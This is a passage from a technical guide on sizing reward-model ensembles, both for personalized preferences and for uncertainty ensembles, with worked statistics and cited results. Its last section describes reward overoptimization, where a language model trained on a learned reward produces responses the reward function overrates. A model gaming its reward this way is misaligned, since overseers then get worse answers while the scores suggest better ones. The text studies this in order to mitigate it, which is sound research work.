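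*LoRe* calls its number the rank, because the matrix of everyone's rewards has at most that many independent rows. The researchers chose the rank by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50, and chose PAL's number of prototypes in the same way. They report accuracy only for the chosen sizes, so the results show how well the methods work but not how sensitive they are to the number. Each cell gives the accuracy for known users, then for new ones:

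| Dataset | Comparisons per known / new user | One reward function | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 45 / 9 | 86.3% / 86.4% | 85.0% / 86.5% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 150 / 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 64.4% / 63.8% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 / 4 | 64.0% / 61.0% | 70.8% / 59.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are artificial, and in this setting nearly every user follows a single model out of ten existing reward models. The users therefore fall into ten groups, so the result isn't evidence that shared functions handle mixtures better than a group ensemble would. The gain on Reddit TL;DR, which has real annotators, is only 2 to 3 points. The 10-point gain for new PRISM users is surprising given only about four comparisons per user, and Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from individual preferences on the same dataset.

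*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* later compared methods on PersonalLLM and didn't reproduce LoRe's advantage. LoRe reached 89.4% for known users and 88.6% for new ones, slightly below the 90% that a single reward function reached. PReF, another shared-function method, scored 94.4% for known users but only 81.1% for new ones. PAL had a similar gap on PRISM, and a developer who validated only on known users would have missed both gaps.

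Cross-validation for choosing the number of shared reward functions should hold out whole people and fit each held-out person's weights from as many comparisons as a new user will supply. A number chosen with 50 comparisons per person may be far too high for a product that collects only five from each user.

### Three experiments that vary the number

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* presents a method called PReF and calls the shared functions base reward functions. The paper tests different numbers of them on a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o simulated 1,500 participants, using the profiles those participants had written. With 40 answers from each new user, predictions improved up to about six functions and very little after that. With six functions, a language model judged PReF's responses better than non-personalized ones 77% of the time after 5 answers from the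 user, and 80% of the time after 10. A reward function trained only on one user's votes needed over 500 comparisons to perform well.

PReF also chooses which pairs to show a new user, picking those whose predicted score gap is most uncertain. About 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones, so a developer who can choose the questions can use more functions. In a test with 28 human volunteers, the researchers reused functions learned from simulated users and fitted each person's weights from 15 comparisons. The personalized answers had a 67% win rate over GPT-4o's default ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

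Barreto and colleagues, who call the shared functions reward features, knew the correct number because they had invented the users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or share of adverbs, which allows 8,192 kinds of user. The researchers typically trained on 60 raters and tested on 500 new users. When users disagreed strongly, accuracy held up well only with 32 or more learned functions, over twice the correct number. One likely reason is that the learned functions only approximate the 13 properties, so the model needs extra ones.

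With 32 functions, accuracy for new users rose as follows:

| Comparisons per new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

With 128 functions, more than the usual number of raters, the model also kept improving slightly as it got more comparisons. The developers fitted each user's weights with a limited number of small gradient steps, which may have had much the same effect as shrinkage, so the result doesn't mean that 128 freely fitted weights would work with 30 comparisons.

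Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, get their functions, which they call decomposed reward models, without knowing who voted. For each of 550,000 pairs, they subtract the rejected response's internal features from those of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction serves as a reward function. A component's weight depends only on its own loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ on the new user's votes:

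$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal{L}_j}}$$

The method can use 100 components with only five votes because it doesn't have to fit 100 weights jointly. Accuracy improved up to about 100 components and then leveled off. With only three votes, the results were unstable, and fewer components sometimes did better.

The "new users" in these tests were criteria, such as humor or scientific rigor. On the smaller of two reward models, five votes per criterion and 100 principal components gave an average accuracy of 90%, compared with 71% for a single trained function. Replacing the components with 100 random directions gave 85%, so about 70% of the gain came from having many directions to weight rather than from using principal components.

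The math is another reason not to interpret 100 as a number of human tastes. Let $z$ be the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' features. The analysis uses the average of $zz^\top$, which doesn't change when a vote is reversed, because $z$ just becomes $-z$. The votes can affect the components only through the mean of $z$, which the method subtracts. So the components mostly describe how the responses differ, regardless of what people think of them.

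### Reading a plot of singular values

Before training anything, the developer can estimate the number from a plot of singular values. The votes go in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where +1 is a vote for the first response, −1 is a vote for the second and 0 is a missing vote. Singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of layers. Each entry in a layer is a number for the user multiplied by a number for the pair, and the layer's singular value measures its size. If the table contained exact score differences instead of votes, and each user's scores combined *k* shared functions, at most *k* singular values would be above zero.

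With real votes, the developer plots the values from largest to smallest and looks for an elbow, where a steep drop becomes a slow decline. In the PReF experiment, the elbow was near six, where the accuracy curve also flattened. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset with simulated votes.

Even with perfect data, the later singular values can be misleading, because a vote records only the sign of a score gap. If everyone in the two-taste population voted consistently on every pair, the singular values would be in the proportions 1, 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/5, 1/5 and so on. The elbow after the second value correctly indicates two functions. But the later values account for 19% of the total squared size, so a developer who tried to capture 95% of it would use far too many functions.

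Sampling noise adds large values of its own. By a standard result about random matrices, coin-toss votes produce singular values up to about

$$\sqrt{\text{votes per user}} + \sqrt{\text{votes per pair}}.$$

The simulated PRISM data have about 73 votes per user and 50 per pair, so the limit is 15.6. Some real tastes are too weak to stand out from this noise. A layer becomes visible only if its share of the variation in votes is above roughly

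$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{votes per user} \times \text{votes per pair}}},$$

which is 1.7% for these data. With 20 votes per annotator and 4 per pair, as in the example, the threshold is 11%. Groups A, B and C account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the variation, so the plot would probably show two layers and miss C. A trained reward function can do better because it uses similarities between responses, whereas the decomposition treats every pair as unrelated to the others.

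Uneven participation can have the opposite effect. The largest singular value is at least as large as the length of any row, so one annotator with 400 votes guarantees a value of 20 or more, even if they clicked at random. The plot also requires several people to judge the same pairs. The original PRISM doesn't have this overlap, so PReF uses simulated votes.

A developer can estimate the noise directly by shuffling the votes on each pair among the people who judged it. This preserves every vote fraction and everyone's number of votes, but removes consistency in an individual's choices. After subtracting each pair's average vote from both the original and shuffled tables, the developer counts the original table's singular values that exceed the shuffled table's largest, and adds one function for what people agree on. The total is a reasonable starting point for cross-validation but can't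 replace it, because with enough votes the tail of the two-taste population would also exceed the noise.

### When a group model is still preferable

Each user's reward combines the shared functions differently, so a system needs a way to act on every user's reward. *LoRe* points to methods that train one language model per shared function and blend the models for each user when generating a response. Barreto and colleagues instead score up to 40 candidate responses with the user's reward and return the best. Both approaches require more computation for each answer.

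If a developer can deploy only a few fixed models, users have to share them, so the deployed system is a group ensemble. This applies to the medical exoskeletons that Kim and colleagues discuss, where every control policy needs its own validation. The developer can still learn shared reward functions first, then cluster people by their weights and train one model per cluster. In the two-taste population with four models, people would disagree with their nearest model on 12.5% of pairs on average and 25% at worst. Eight models would halve both figures.

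A group model is also better when people form a few distinct groups, as in the example population. Choosing one of three members takes less evidence than estimating three weights accurately, and a user with few votes at least gets a reward that matches some real people's preferences. If votes are anonymous, a developer can't estimate anyone's weights but can still fit a group ensemble to the vote fractions.

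Sampling by weight and the max-min objective also need members that represent people. PReF's shared functions don't represent people, because a developer can replace them with different combinations of the same functions and adjust everyone's weights so that every user's reward stays the same. Max-min training on the shared functions would then produce a different language model for each choice of combinations, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

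## Checks that show whether the chosen size is wrong

Every method for choosing *k* produces a number, even when the data can't support one. A developer can test that number by looking for groups that no member represents and members that represent nobody. Checks that use existing votes come first, because collecting new votes costs more. Unless stated otherwise, the worked figures assume that people in the example population follow their group's ordering 80% of the time and that each person has made 20 comparisons, linked by an identifier.

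### Could one ordering explain the votes?

This check comes before any fitting. Suppose each response to a prompt has one true score, and annotators add independent random noise to the scores and choose the higher result. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of votes for response $i$ over response $j$. If at least half of the votes favor $i$ over $j$, and at least half favor $j$ over $k$, then

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

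This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. It holds because the gap between $i$ and $k$ is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps, so the votes should be at least as lopsided.

A group of people with different preferences can break the rule. Suppose 60% rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another 20% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 20% rank them 3, 1, 2. Then 80% prefer 1 to 2 and 80% prefer 2 to 3, but only 60% prefer 1 to 3. No single ordering with independent noise produces those shares.

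Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measure the average shortfall:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\;0\big)$$

$T$ contains every set of three responses, ordered from highest to lowest Borda score. In the example above, $D$ is 0.2. Random errors can't cancel in this formula, because it counts shortfalls and ignores surpluses, so even votes from a single ordering give a positive $D$. The test therefore needs a null model, which shows how large $D$ would be by chance:

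1. Fit a curve that predicts $p_{ij}$ from the difference between the two Borda scores. The curve may have any shape that never falls, and must give 0.5 when the scores are equal.
2. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of votes, with as many votes on each pair as in the real data.
3. Compute $D$ for each simulated set, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one.

Chawla and colleagues ran the test on seven open-weight language models, not on human annotators. The models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The null model failed in nearly all cases. Violations remained significant at the 5% level when the researchers fixed the prompt wording and the order of the options.

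The test needs votes on all three pairs among at least three responses to the same prompt. For the 60/20/20 example, the shortfall reaches two standard errors at about 40 votes per pair. With four votes per pair, a developer would have to pool votes from many prompts. The null model is also an approximation because it uses Borda differences in place of score differences. A developer can check the approximation by simulating votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model and measuring how often the test wrongly rejects a single ordering.

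It can also miss real disagreement. If 60% of people rank responses 1, 2, 3 and 40% rank them 3, 2, 1, all three shares are 0.6 and nothing violates the rule. Using the Borda order can also hide a violation. In the population from the first section, 60% rank the responses 1, 2, 3 and 40% rank them 2, 3, 1. Everyone prefers 2 to 3, but only 60% prefer 1 to 3, so the shortfall is 0.4. But the formula gives zero in the Borda order, which is 2, 1, 3. Checking each set of three in the order the majority prefers avoids this problem.

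### Why a violation doesn't give the number

A violation rules out one ordering with independent noise, but the size of the shortfall doesn't show how many orderings are needed. Two rankings produced a shortfall of 0.4 in the last example, while three produced 0.2 in the one before. Halpern and colleagues also point out that many different mixtures can produce exactly the same vote fractions.

In the mixtures fitted by Chawla and colleagues, the excess of $D$ over the null was only loosely related to the number of components. For the model OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the typical excess was 0.077, yet the fitted mixture had only one component. For GPT-OSS 20B on the Moral Machine, the excess was only 0.026, but the effective number of components was 3.9.

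Violations can also come from noise that is correlated across items, or from one person judging different pairs by different criteria. Some violations are persistent mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, 3rd by population in two of its fitted components and 41st in the largest component. City populations have a correct order, so a developer has no reason to give each mistaken ordering its own reward function. The remaining checks identify where a particular ensemble fails.

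### Annotators whom no member predicts

Average accuracy can hide a group that the ensemble has left out. To see how accuracy varies across annotators, a developer uses half of each annotator's votes to assign them to a member, then measures how often that member predicts the other half. If the same votes were used for both steps, larger ensembles would look better merely because there would be more members to match with each annotator.

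With two members that follow A and B, expected accuracy is 80% for people in those groups and 50% for people in C. The average is 77%, compared with 80% for the correct three members. A developer could easily dismiss a three-point drop in the average but would find the 30-point gap between C and the other groups harder to ignore.

However, individual accuracies are noisy. With ten held-out votes each, five or fewer votes are predicted correctly for about 62 of C's 100 people, but also for about 30 of the 900 people in A and B. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated how reliable each MultiPref annotator was and found most scores between 0.5 and 0.8, with a long tail below 0.4 that came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs.

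A developer can subtract the spread that chance would produce. If $a_i$ is annotator $i$'s accuracy on $n_i$ held-out votes, the estimated variance of people's true accuracies is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_i) \;-\; \text{average of } \frac{a_i(1-a_i)}{n_i-1}.$$

In the two-member example, the observed variance is about 0.025, of which chance accounts for 0.017. The remaining 0.008 corresponds to a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With three members, the correct number, the remainder is zero on average.

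A positive remainder means the ensemble predicts some people worse than others. It doesn't show why, because people who click at random score 50%, as C's members do.

### Residuals that move together

People who share a missing ordering depart from the ensemble's predictions on the same pairs and in the same direction. Random clickers don't. To use this difference, a developer computes a residual for every vote:

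$$e_{im} = v_{im} - q_{im}$$

Here $v_{im}$ is 1 if annotator $i$ chose the first response in pair $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $q_{im}$ is the predicted probability that they choose the first response. The prediction should allow for how often each annotator follows their ensemble member's ordering. Otherwise all random clickers will seem to agree, since they all follow the ensemble less often than it predicts.

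Every prediction is 0.5 for C's people, who follow their assigned member only half the time. If that member follows A, they choose the first response 20% of the time on types 1 and 3, and 80% of the time on types 2 and 4. The residuals of two such people are therefore usually both negative on types 1 and 3 and both positive on types 2 and 4. Their average product is 0.09 and their correlation is 0.36, whereas both are zero for two random clickers.

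The check needs pairs that several people have judged. If each annotator sees 20 of 5,000 pairs at random, there will be about 400 cases where two of the 100 members of C judged the same pair. That is enough to make the correlation obvious if the developer looks at those members, but it almost disappears when averaged over everyone, because only 1% of all pairs of annotators are both in C. The developer can use some of each person's votes to find the people with low accuracy, then compute the correlations from those people's remaining votes.

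Residuals can be correlated even when no member is missing. If a reward function scores a response wrongly, everyone's residuals on that pair shift in the same direction, including those of people in well-represented groups. Subtracting each pair's average residual removes this effect. Annotators who tend to choose the response on the left also have correlated residuals, unless the developer randomizes the order of the responses for each person.

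### Error on pairs where a known minority dissents

A developer may know in advance that a group exists, perhaps from a survey or because the system has to serve speakers of a particular language. The most direct check is then to measure the ensemble's error only on pairs where that group disagrees with the rest. The test votes don't need identifiers, as long as something else shows which pairs to use.

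Even on type 3 pairs, the calibration error can look harmless. The best two-member ensemble has an error of only 0.01 on them in the original example population, where people never waver. Comparing the ensemble's dissenting weight with the group's real share is more informative, because on those pairs the weight is zero and the share is 10%.

A developer who has no such list might use the votes to find contested pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) ranks examples with measures such as the share of annotators outside the majority and the chance that two annotators disagree. Either would work here, but the votes used to select a pair shouldn't also be used to measure the error on it. If a developer picks the type 3 pairs on which at least one of four annotators dissented, the dissenters' share on these pairs averages 29%, although only 10% of the population would dissent. Even a perfect ensemble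 would then seem to neglect the minority. The developer can avoid this bias by using half of each pair's votes for selection and the other half to measure error.

A large error on these pairs can also occur when a member ranks them correctly but has too little weight in the ensemble. Refitting the weights takes much less compute than training a new reward function, so it is the better first step.

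### Members that duplicate each other

One way to check for too many members is to have every member rank the same responses and compute Kendall's rank correlation between each pair of members, as Halpern and colleagues did. A correlation of 0.8 means that two members agree on the order of 90% of response pairs.

A developer can find a useful cutoff for duplicates by training the same member twice with different random seeds, though no cutoff is universal. If two supposedly distinct members are as similar as those two copies, they are probably duplicates. The responses used to compare members should come from the prompts and models that the system will use, because any two members look alike on a set with one plainly good answer and several poor ones.

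High correlation isn't enough reason to merge two members. If a group disagrees with the majority on only 5% of pairs, the two groups' members have a correlation of 0.9, but those pairs may be the ones the smaller group cares about most. The developer should check held-out votes on the pairs the two members order differently. If the people assigned to each member agree with its ordering of those pairs, the difference is real.

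### Small members and uncertain assignments

It helps to list each member's weight, the number of people assigned to it and the number of votes they cast. A member with a weight of 0.02 and 400 votes needs more scrutiny than one with 12,000 votes. The effective number of members can't replace this list, because small groups barely change it. A good estimate of a member's weight doesn't guarantee a good reward function. In one of Chawla and colleagues' tests on artificial votes with five components, the fit recovered all five weights accurately, but most of the remaining error in the scores was in the smallest components.

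In a mixture model, the developer can also check how clearly the fit assigns each person to one ensemble member. If two members are copies of group A's ordering with weights of 0.35 and 0.25, everyone in group A has a 58% probability of belonging to the first and 42% to the second, however many votes they cast. If the two members are distinct, more votes usually make the assignment clearer.

Some uncertainty about which member an annotator belongs to is normal. Even with the correct three members, about a tenth of the example's annotators can't be assigned to any member with a probability above 90%, because 20 comparisons aren't always enough. The developer can find the share to expect in a real dataset by simulating votes from the fitted model and repeating the assignment.

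An assignment can be confident even when no member fits the person well, because the probabilities only compare the members in the ensemble. If the ensemble has members for A and B but not C, nearly half of C's people still have an assignment above 90%, because their votes happened to favor one of the two wrong orderings.

### Members that don't reappear

If a member of the ensemble captures something systematic in the votes, it should reappear when the developer repeats the fit. The developer can refit from new random starts on the same data to check whether the result depends on the optimization, and refit on bootstrap samples to check whether it depends on which people took part. For each bootstrap sample, the developer draws 1,000 annotators with replacement from the original 1,000 and keeps all of each person's votes. Resampling individual votes would be too lenient a test, because almost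 all of the same people would remain in the sample.

Members have no fixed numbering, so the second member in one run may correspond to the fourth in another. Before comparing runs, the developer has to match them:

1. Have the members from both runs rank the same responses.
2. Compute the rank correlation between each member of the first run and each member of the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

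The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, does the third step efficiently. Chawla and colleagues used it to align the chains of their Bayesian fit. Simply taking the most similar pair first can give a poor match. Suppose members X and Y from the first run have these correlations with P and Q from the second:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Matching X with P leaves Y with Q, for a total correlation of 1.0, while matching X with Q and Y with P gives 1.6. Matching members by weight is simpler, but fails when two weights are similar enough to swap places between runs. If the runs have equal numbers of members, one-to-one matching gives every member a partner, however poor the match, so the developer should look at each correlation and not just the average.

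For clusters of people, an alternative is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of people in both clusters by the number in at least one. Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, used it to test a clustering of 25 language models based on their reasoning about 350 questions. They resampled the questions 500 times, repeating the clustering each time and matching each original cluster to the most similar new one. With three clusters, the average similarity was 0.767. But a second clustering method, also with three clusters, put one model in a cluster by itself, so the methods agreed on the number of clusters but not their members.

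Their matching lets two original clusters share the same partner, which helps find duplicates. If a resample merges two equal halves of group A, each half matches the merged cluster with a similarity of 0.5.

A small group can fail this check even if it is real. A group of five people contributes two draws or fewer to about 12% of bootstrap samples, which may be too little data for the fit to find the group. But a member based on a systematic recording mistake will pass the check, because it reappears every time. If all the members change from run to run, people's tastes may vary continuously, with many equally good ways to divide people into groups.

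### Asking people again

A small member that keeps reappearing could represent a real group or a persistent flaw in the data. To help find out which, the developer can collect new votes from people assigned to that member, using new pairs on which it disagrees with the largest group's member. Several people judge each pair, and each person later judges some pairs again.

The expected results depend on who these people are. In the last row, each person has stable preferences that the others don't share:

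| People assigned to the small member | Choose what the member predicts | Agree with each other | Repeat their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real group, such as C | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Ordinary members of A, separated by chance | 20% | 68% | 68% |
| Random clickers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| People with individual tastes | 50% | 50% | 68% |

The 68% is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, the chance that two votes both follow an ordering or both depart from it. The developer needs all three measurements because ordinary members of A agree with each other just as often as members of C do, but don't support the ordering that the new member is supposed to represent. Personal weights on shared reward functions serve people with individual tastes better than another group member does.

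Twenty people judging ten pairs each are easily enough to distinguish 80% from 50% in the first column. Distinguishing a 68% repeat rate from 50% takes about 60 repeated choices. If the original votes were anonymous, the developer has to recruit new people and have each judge several of the disputed pairs.

Another check is to compare agreement within a group of raters with agreement between its members and outsiders. *GRASP* (2023) uses the ratio of the two and corrects its significance tests for the number of groups. In one of its datasets, the ratio was 1.07 for raters aged 18 to 30 and 0.85 for those aged 30 to 50, who agreed with each other less than with people of other ages. Being in the same demographic group therefore doesn't establish that raters share a preference.

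### How consistent real people are

People don't always give the same answer when they are asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They switched the patients' positions at random, so that someone who always chose the same side of the screen wouldn't seem consistent. In the larger study, with 82 participants, people chose their more frequent answer over 99% of the time on average when nearly everyone agreed about the case, and 86% to 88% of the time when the case was controversial. Someone clicking at random would score about 59% on 20 repetitions, because the measure counts whichever answer turns out to be more common.

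The only comparable figures here for chatbot responses are lower and come from a very small test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices after three days and favored the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for responses they had first called much better and 59% for those called slightly better, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Random answers would score below 50%, because people could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat.

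The suspect group's repeat rate therefore needs a baseline from an established group, measured on pairs that the established group finds equally difficult. Everyone would look consistent on easy pairs and inconsistent on pairs that give them nothing to prefer. For example, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRISM annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

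Ghafouri and colleagues recommend changing the wording and presentation order, and asking again later. They warn that these checks can't detect someone who consistently misunderstands the task. Asking a few people to explain their choices may be the only way to discover such a misunderstanding.

Inconsistency is a poor reason to remove annotators automatically. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators in a dataset of harm ratings rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The filter may have removed noise, but it also disproportionately removed annotators who rated prompts as less harmful.

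### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity fails more than chance allows | Several orderings, correlated noise or persistent mistakes | Fit two or more members and compare held-out error |
| Some annotators have low accuracy and correlated residuals | A missing group | Train a new member, starting with these people |
| Some annotators have low accuracy but uncorrelated residuals | Carelessness or individual tastes | Ask them to repeat some choices |
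| Error is high where a known minority dissents | A missing member, or one with too little weight | Refit the weights, then try another member |
| Residuals on a pair shift in the same direction for everyone | A poorly trained reward function | Retrain it or collect more data |
| Two members rank responses alike and share the same people | A duplicate | Merge them and check the held-out error |
| A small member disappears in new runs | Noise, or a group with too few votes | Remove it, or collect votes if the group matters |
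| A small member keeps reappearing | A real group or a systematic error | Collect fresh votes and ask for reasons |
| Every member changes between runs | Poor optimization or continuous tastes | Use more starts, then try shared reward functions |

The next table applies the checks to the example population. The six-member readings are invented. In the columns for two and three members, the bootstrap results are what one would expect from groups this large, and the other figures follow from the population's definition.

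| Check | Two members | Three members | Six members (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for A, B and C | 80%, 80%, 50% | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80%, 80%, 78% |
| Weight opposing the majority on type 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| Residual correlation within C | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest rank correlation between members | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| People without a 90% assignment | about 10% | about 10% | 65% |
| Smallest weight | about 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
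| Members that reappear in most bootstrap samples | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

The two-member ensemble passes every check for surplus members. Only the first three rows show that it omits C, and all three indicate that it needs another member. The three-member ensemble passes every check. Testing the votes for strong stochastic transitivity would give the same result in all three columns, because that test doesn't involve the ensemble.

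Suppose the six members have weights of 0.35, 0.24, 0.28, 0.09, 0.025 and 0.015. The first two both follow group A's preferences and have a rank correlation of 0.93, so the developer merges them and finds that held-out error doesn't rise. The smallest member rarely reappears when the ensemble is refitted, and the 15 people assigned to it choose what it predicts on only 22% of new pairs. Those people are ordinary members of group A whom the fit separated by chance.

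The member with a weight of 0.025 is harder to judge. It reappears in nearly every sample, and its 25 people agree with each other and repeat their choices. But it scores the second response higher on every pair type, including type 4, where everyone else prefers the first. When the developer asks why, these people say they thought they were supposed to mark the worse response. The developer reverses their votes and refits the ensemble with three members.

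## Choosing the size when the members measure uncertainty

An uncertainty ensemble consists of copies of one reward function, and disagreement among the copies is a sign of error. The developer usually trains them on the same votes from different random starts. The number of preference groups doesn't affect how many copies to train.

Adding copies can't give a minority more influence. In the example population, a majority prefers the first response on every pair type, so with enough votes a hundred copies would all rank the first response higher, whatever groups B and C prefer. The copies also wouldn't show that people disagree. On a pair that splits the population 60/40, they would all converge on a score gap of 0.41, because disagreement between copies shrinks as votes accumulate even when the groups still disagree.

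Using several copies of a reward function protects against overoptimization. When developers train a language model to score higher on a learned reward function, the quality of its responses usually improves at first and then often declines, because the model starts producing responses that the reward function overrates. If only one copy overrates a response, the others can lower the combined score. How many copies are needed depends on how the developer combines the scores and how often the copies make the same mistakes.

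### Averaging the scores

Suppose each member's error on a response averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors consists of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The table gives the result as a multiple of one member's variance. The last column gives the smallest ensemble size at which one more member would reduce that multiple by less than 0.01.

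| Correlation | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Little gain from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 members |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 7 members |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.901 | 3 members |

Lowering the correlation can therefore help more than adding members. Three members with a correlation of 0.3 do as well as fifteen with a correlation of 0.5.

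*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same formula as an effective ensemble size, $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. This is the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance, and it cannot exceed $1/\rho$. It differs from the effective number of members in the section on mixtures, which depends only on the weights. In a test with existing learned judges, a panel of four had an effective size of about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, which would limit the effective size to 1.8 however many judges were added.

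Variance matters because optimization favors responses whose scores are too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a system generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest average score, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, where $v$ is the variance of the average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5 between members, the bound is the same for one member and 16 responses, three members and 64 responses, or an unlimited number of members and 256 responses. A developer who samples more responses because the ensemble seems safer can quickly cancel its benefit.

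### Taking the lowest score

A more cautious developer gives each response the lowest score from any member. This resembles the max-min objective, which compares the members' average scores over many responses, but here the member giving the lowest score can change from one response to the next.

The lowest score keeps falling as the ensemble grows. For independent, normally distributed errors, it is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true value with three members, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, these figures are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because the shared part of the error moves all the scores together.

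Using the lowest score penalizes responses more when the members are less sure about them, which can change the ranking. Suppose response X has a true value of 1 and each member's error has a standard deviation of 1, while response Y has a true value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With two members, the expected lowest scores are 0.44 for X and 0.39 for Y, so X is ahead. With three, they are 0.15 and 0.33, and with ten, −0.54 and 0.19. Just by adding members, the developer has made the system more cautious, and here it prefers the worse response.

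This may explain a result in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which tests a pessimistic ensemble method called PEPO on a simulated choice among 20 answers. PEPO found the best answer with every ensemble size and all five random seeds, but it did best with three members and learned more slowly with larger ensembles. The paper's guideline is to use the smallest ensemble that is pessimistic enough.

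Subtracting a penalty for the members' variance lets the developer choose how cautious to be separately from the number of members. However, a few members give a poor estimate of the variance. With $k$ members and normal errors, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$ times the variance, or 100% of it with three members, 71% with five and 32% with twenty. A variance penalty can therefore justify a larger ensemble than averaging alone does. The developer should also divide by $k-1$ when computing the variance, because dividing by $k$ makes the average penalty 20% larger with five members than with three, even if the members are equally reliable.

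As with the max-min objective, the lowest score means little unless the members share a zero point. Otherwise one member might score every response to a prompt lower than the others and always supply the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero. Averaging doesn't need this correction, because a constant offset doesn't change which response to a prompt scores highest.

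### Experiments on the number of members

The usual advice to train about five copies goes back to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which used a much larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. The gold model labelled the training pairs, and the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained small reward functions on the same data with different seeds and used the gold model to judge the resulting responses.

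Coste and colleagues found that four members did noticeably better than three, but in most cases five did about as well as four. They concluded that four or five would probably work best, with diminishing returns after that. The variance formula also predicts diminishing returns, but with a gradual decline rather than a sudden change after four. Many of their reinforcement-learning comparisons used a single training seed, so it is uncertain exactly where the gains level off.

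In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) added members with much less compute by having the reward functions share one language model and differ only in a final linear layer, called a head. When the reward was the lowest of three heads' scores, the trained model did about as well as with three separate reward functions. They wrote that they chose three because earlier work had found no gains from four or five, but the work they cite, by Coste and colleagues, reported a gain from three to four. Their main experiment tested only this ensemble size, so it is evidence that heads can replace separate reward functions, but not that three is the best number.

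Two papers help explain when an ensemble is worth having. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) averaged ten small reward functions that took a language model's stored features as input. Averaging improved the results, but the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran several rounds of collecting preferences and training. The ways of combining reward functions performed similarly, and combining helped more with reward functions of 160 million parameters than with those of 70 million. The paper suggests choosing a method by how much computation it needs.

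Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, compared a much wider range of sizes for process rewards, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. They attached between 10 and 100 heads to one 8-billion-parameter model and used the combined score to choose the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks was:

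| Heads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56.05% |
| 20 | 56.50% |
| 50 | 56.44% |
| 100 | 56.57% |

Using ten times as many heads added only 0.52 points. With 20 heads, accuracy on individual benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 points across three training runs, so chance could explain the whole difference.

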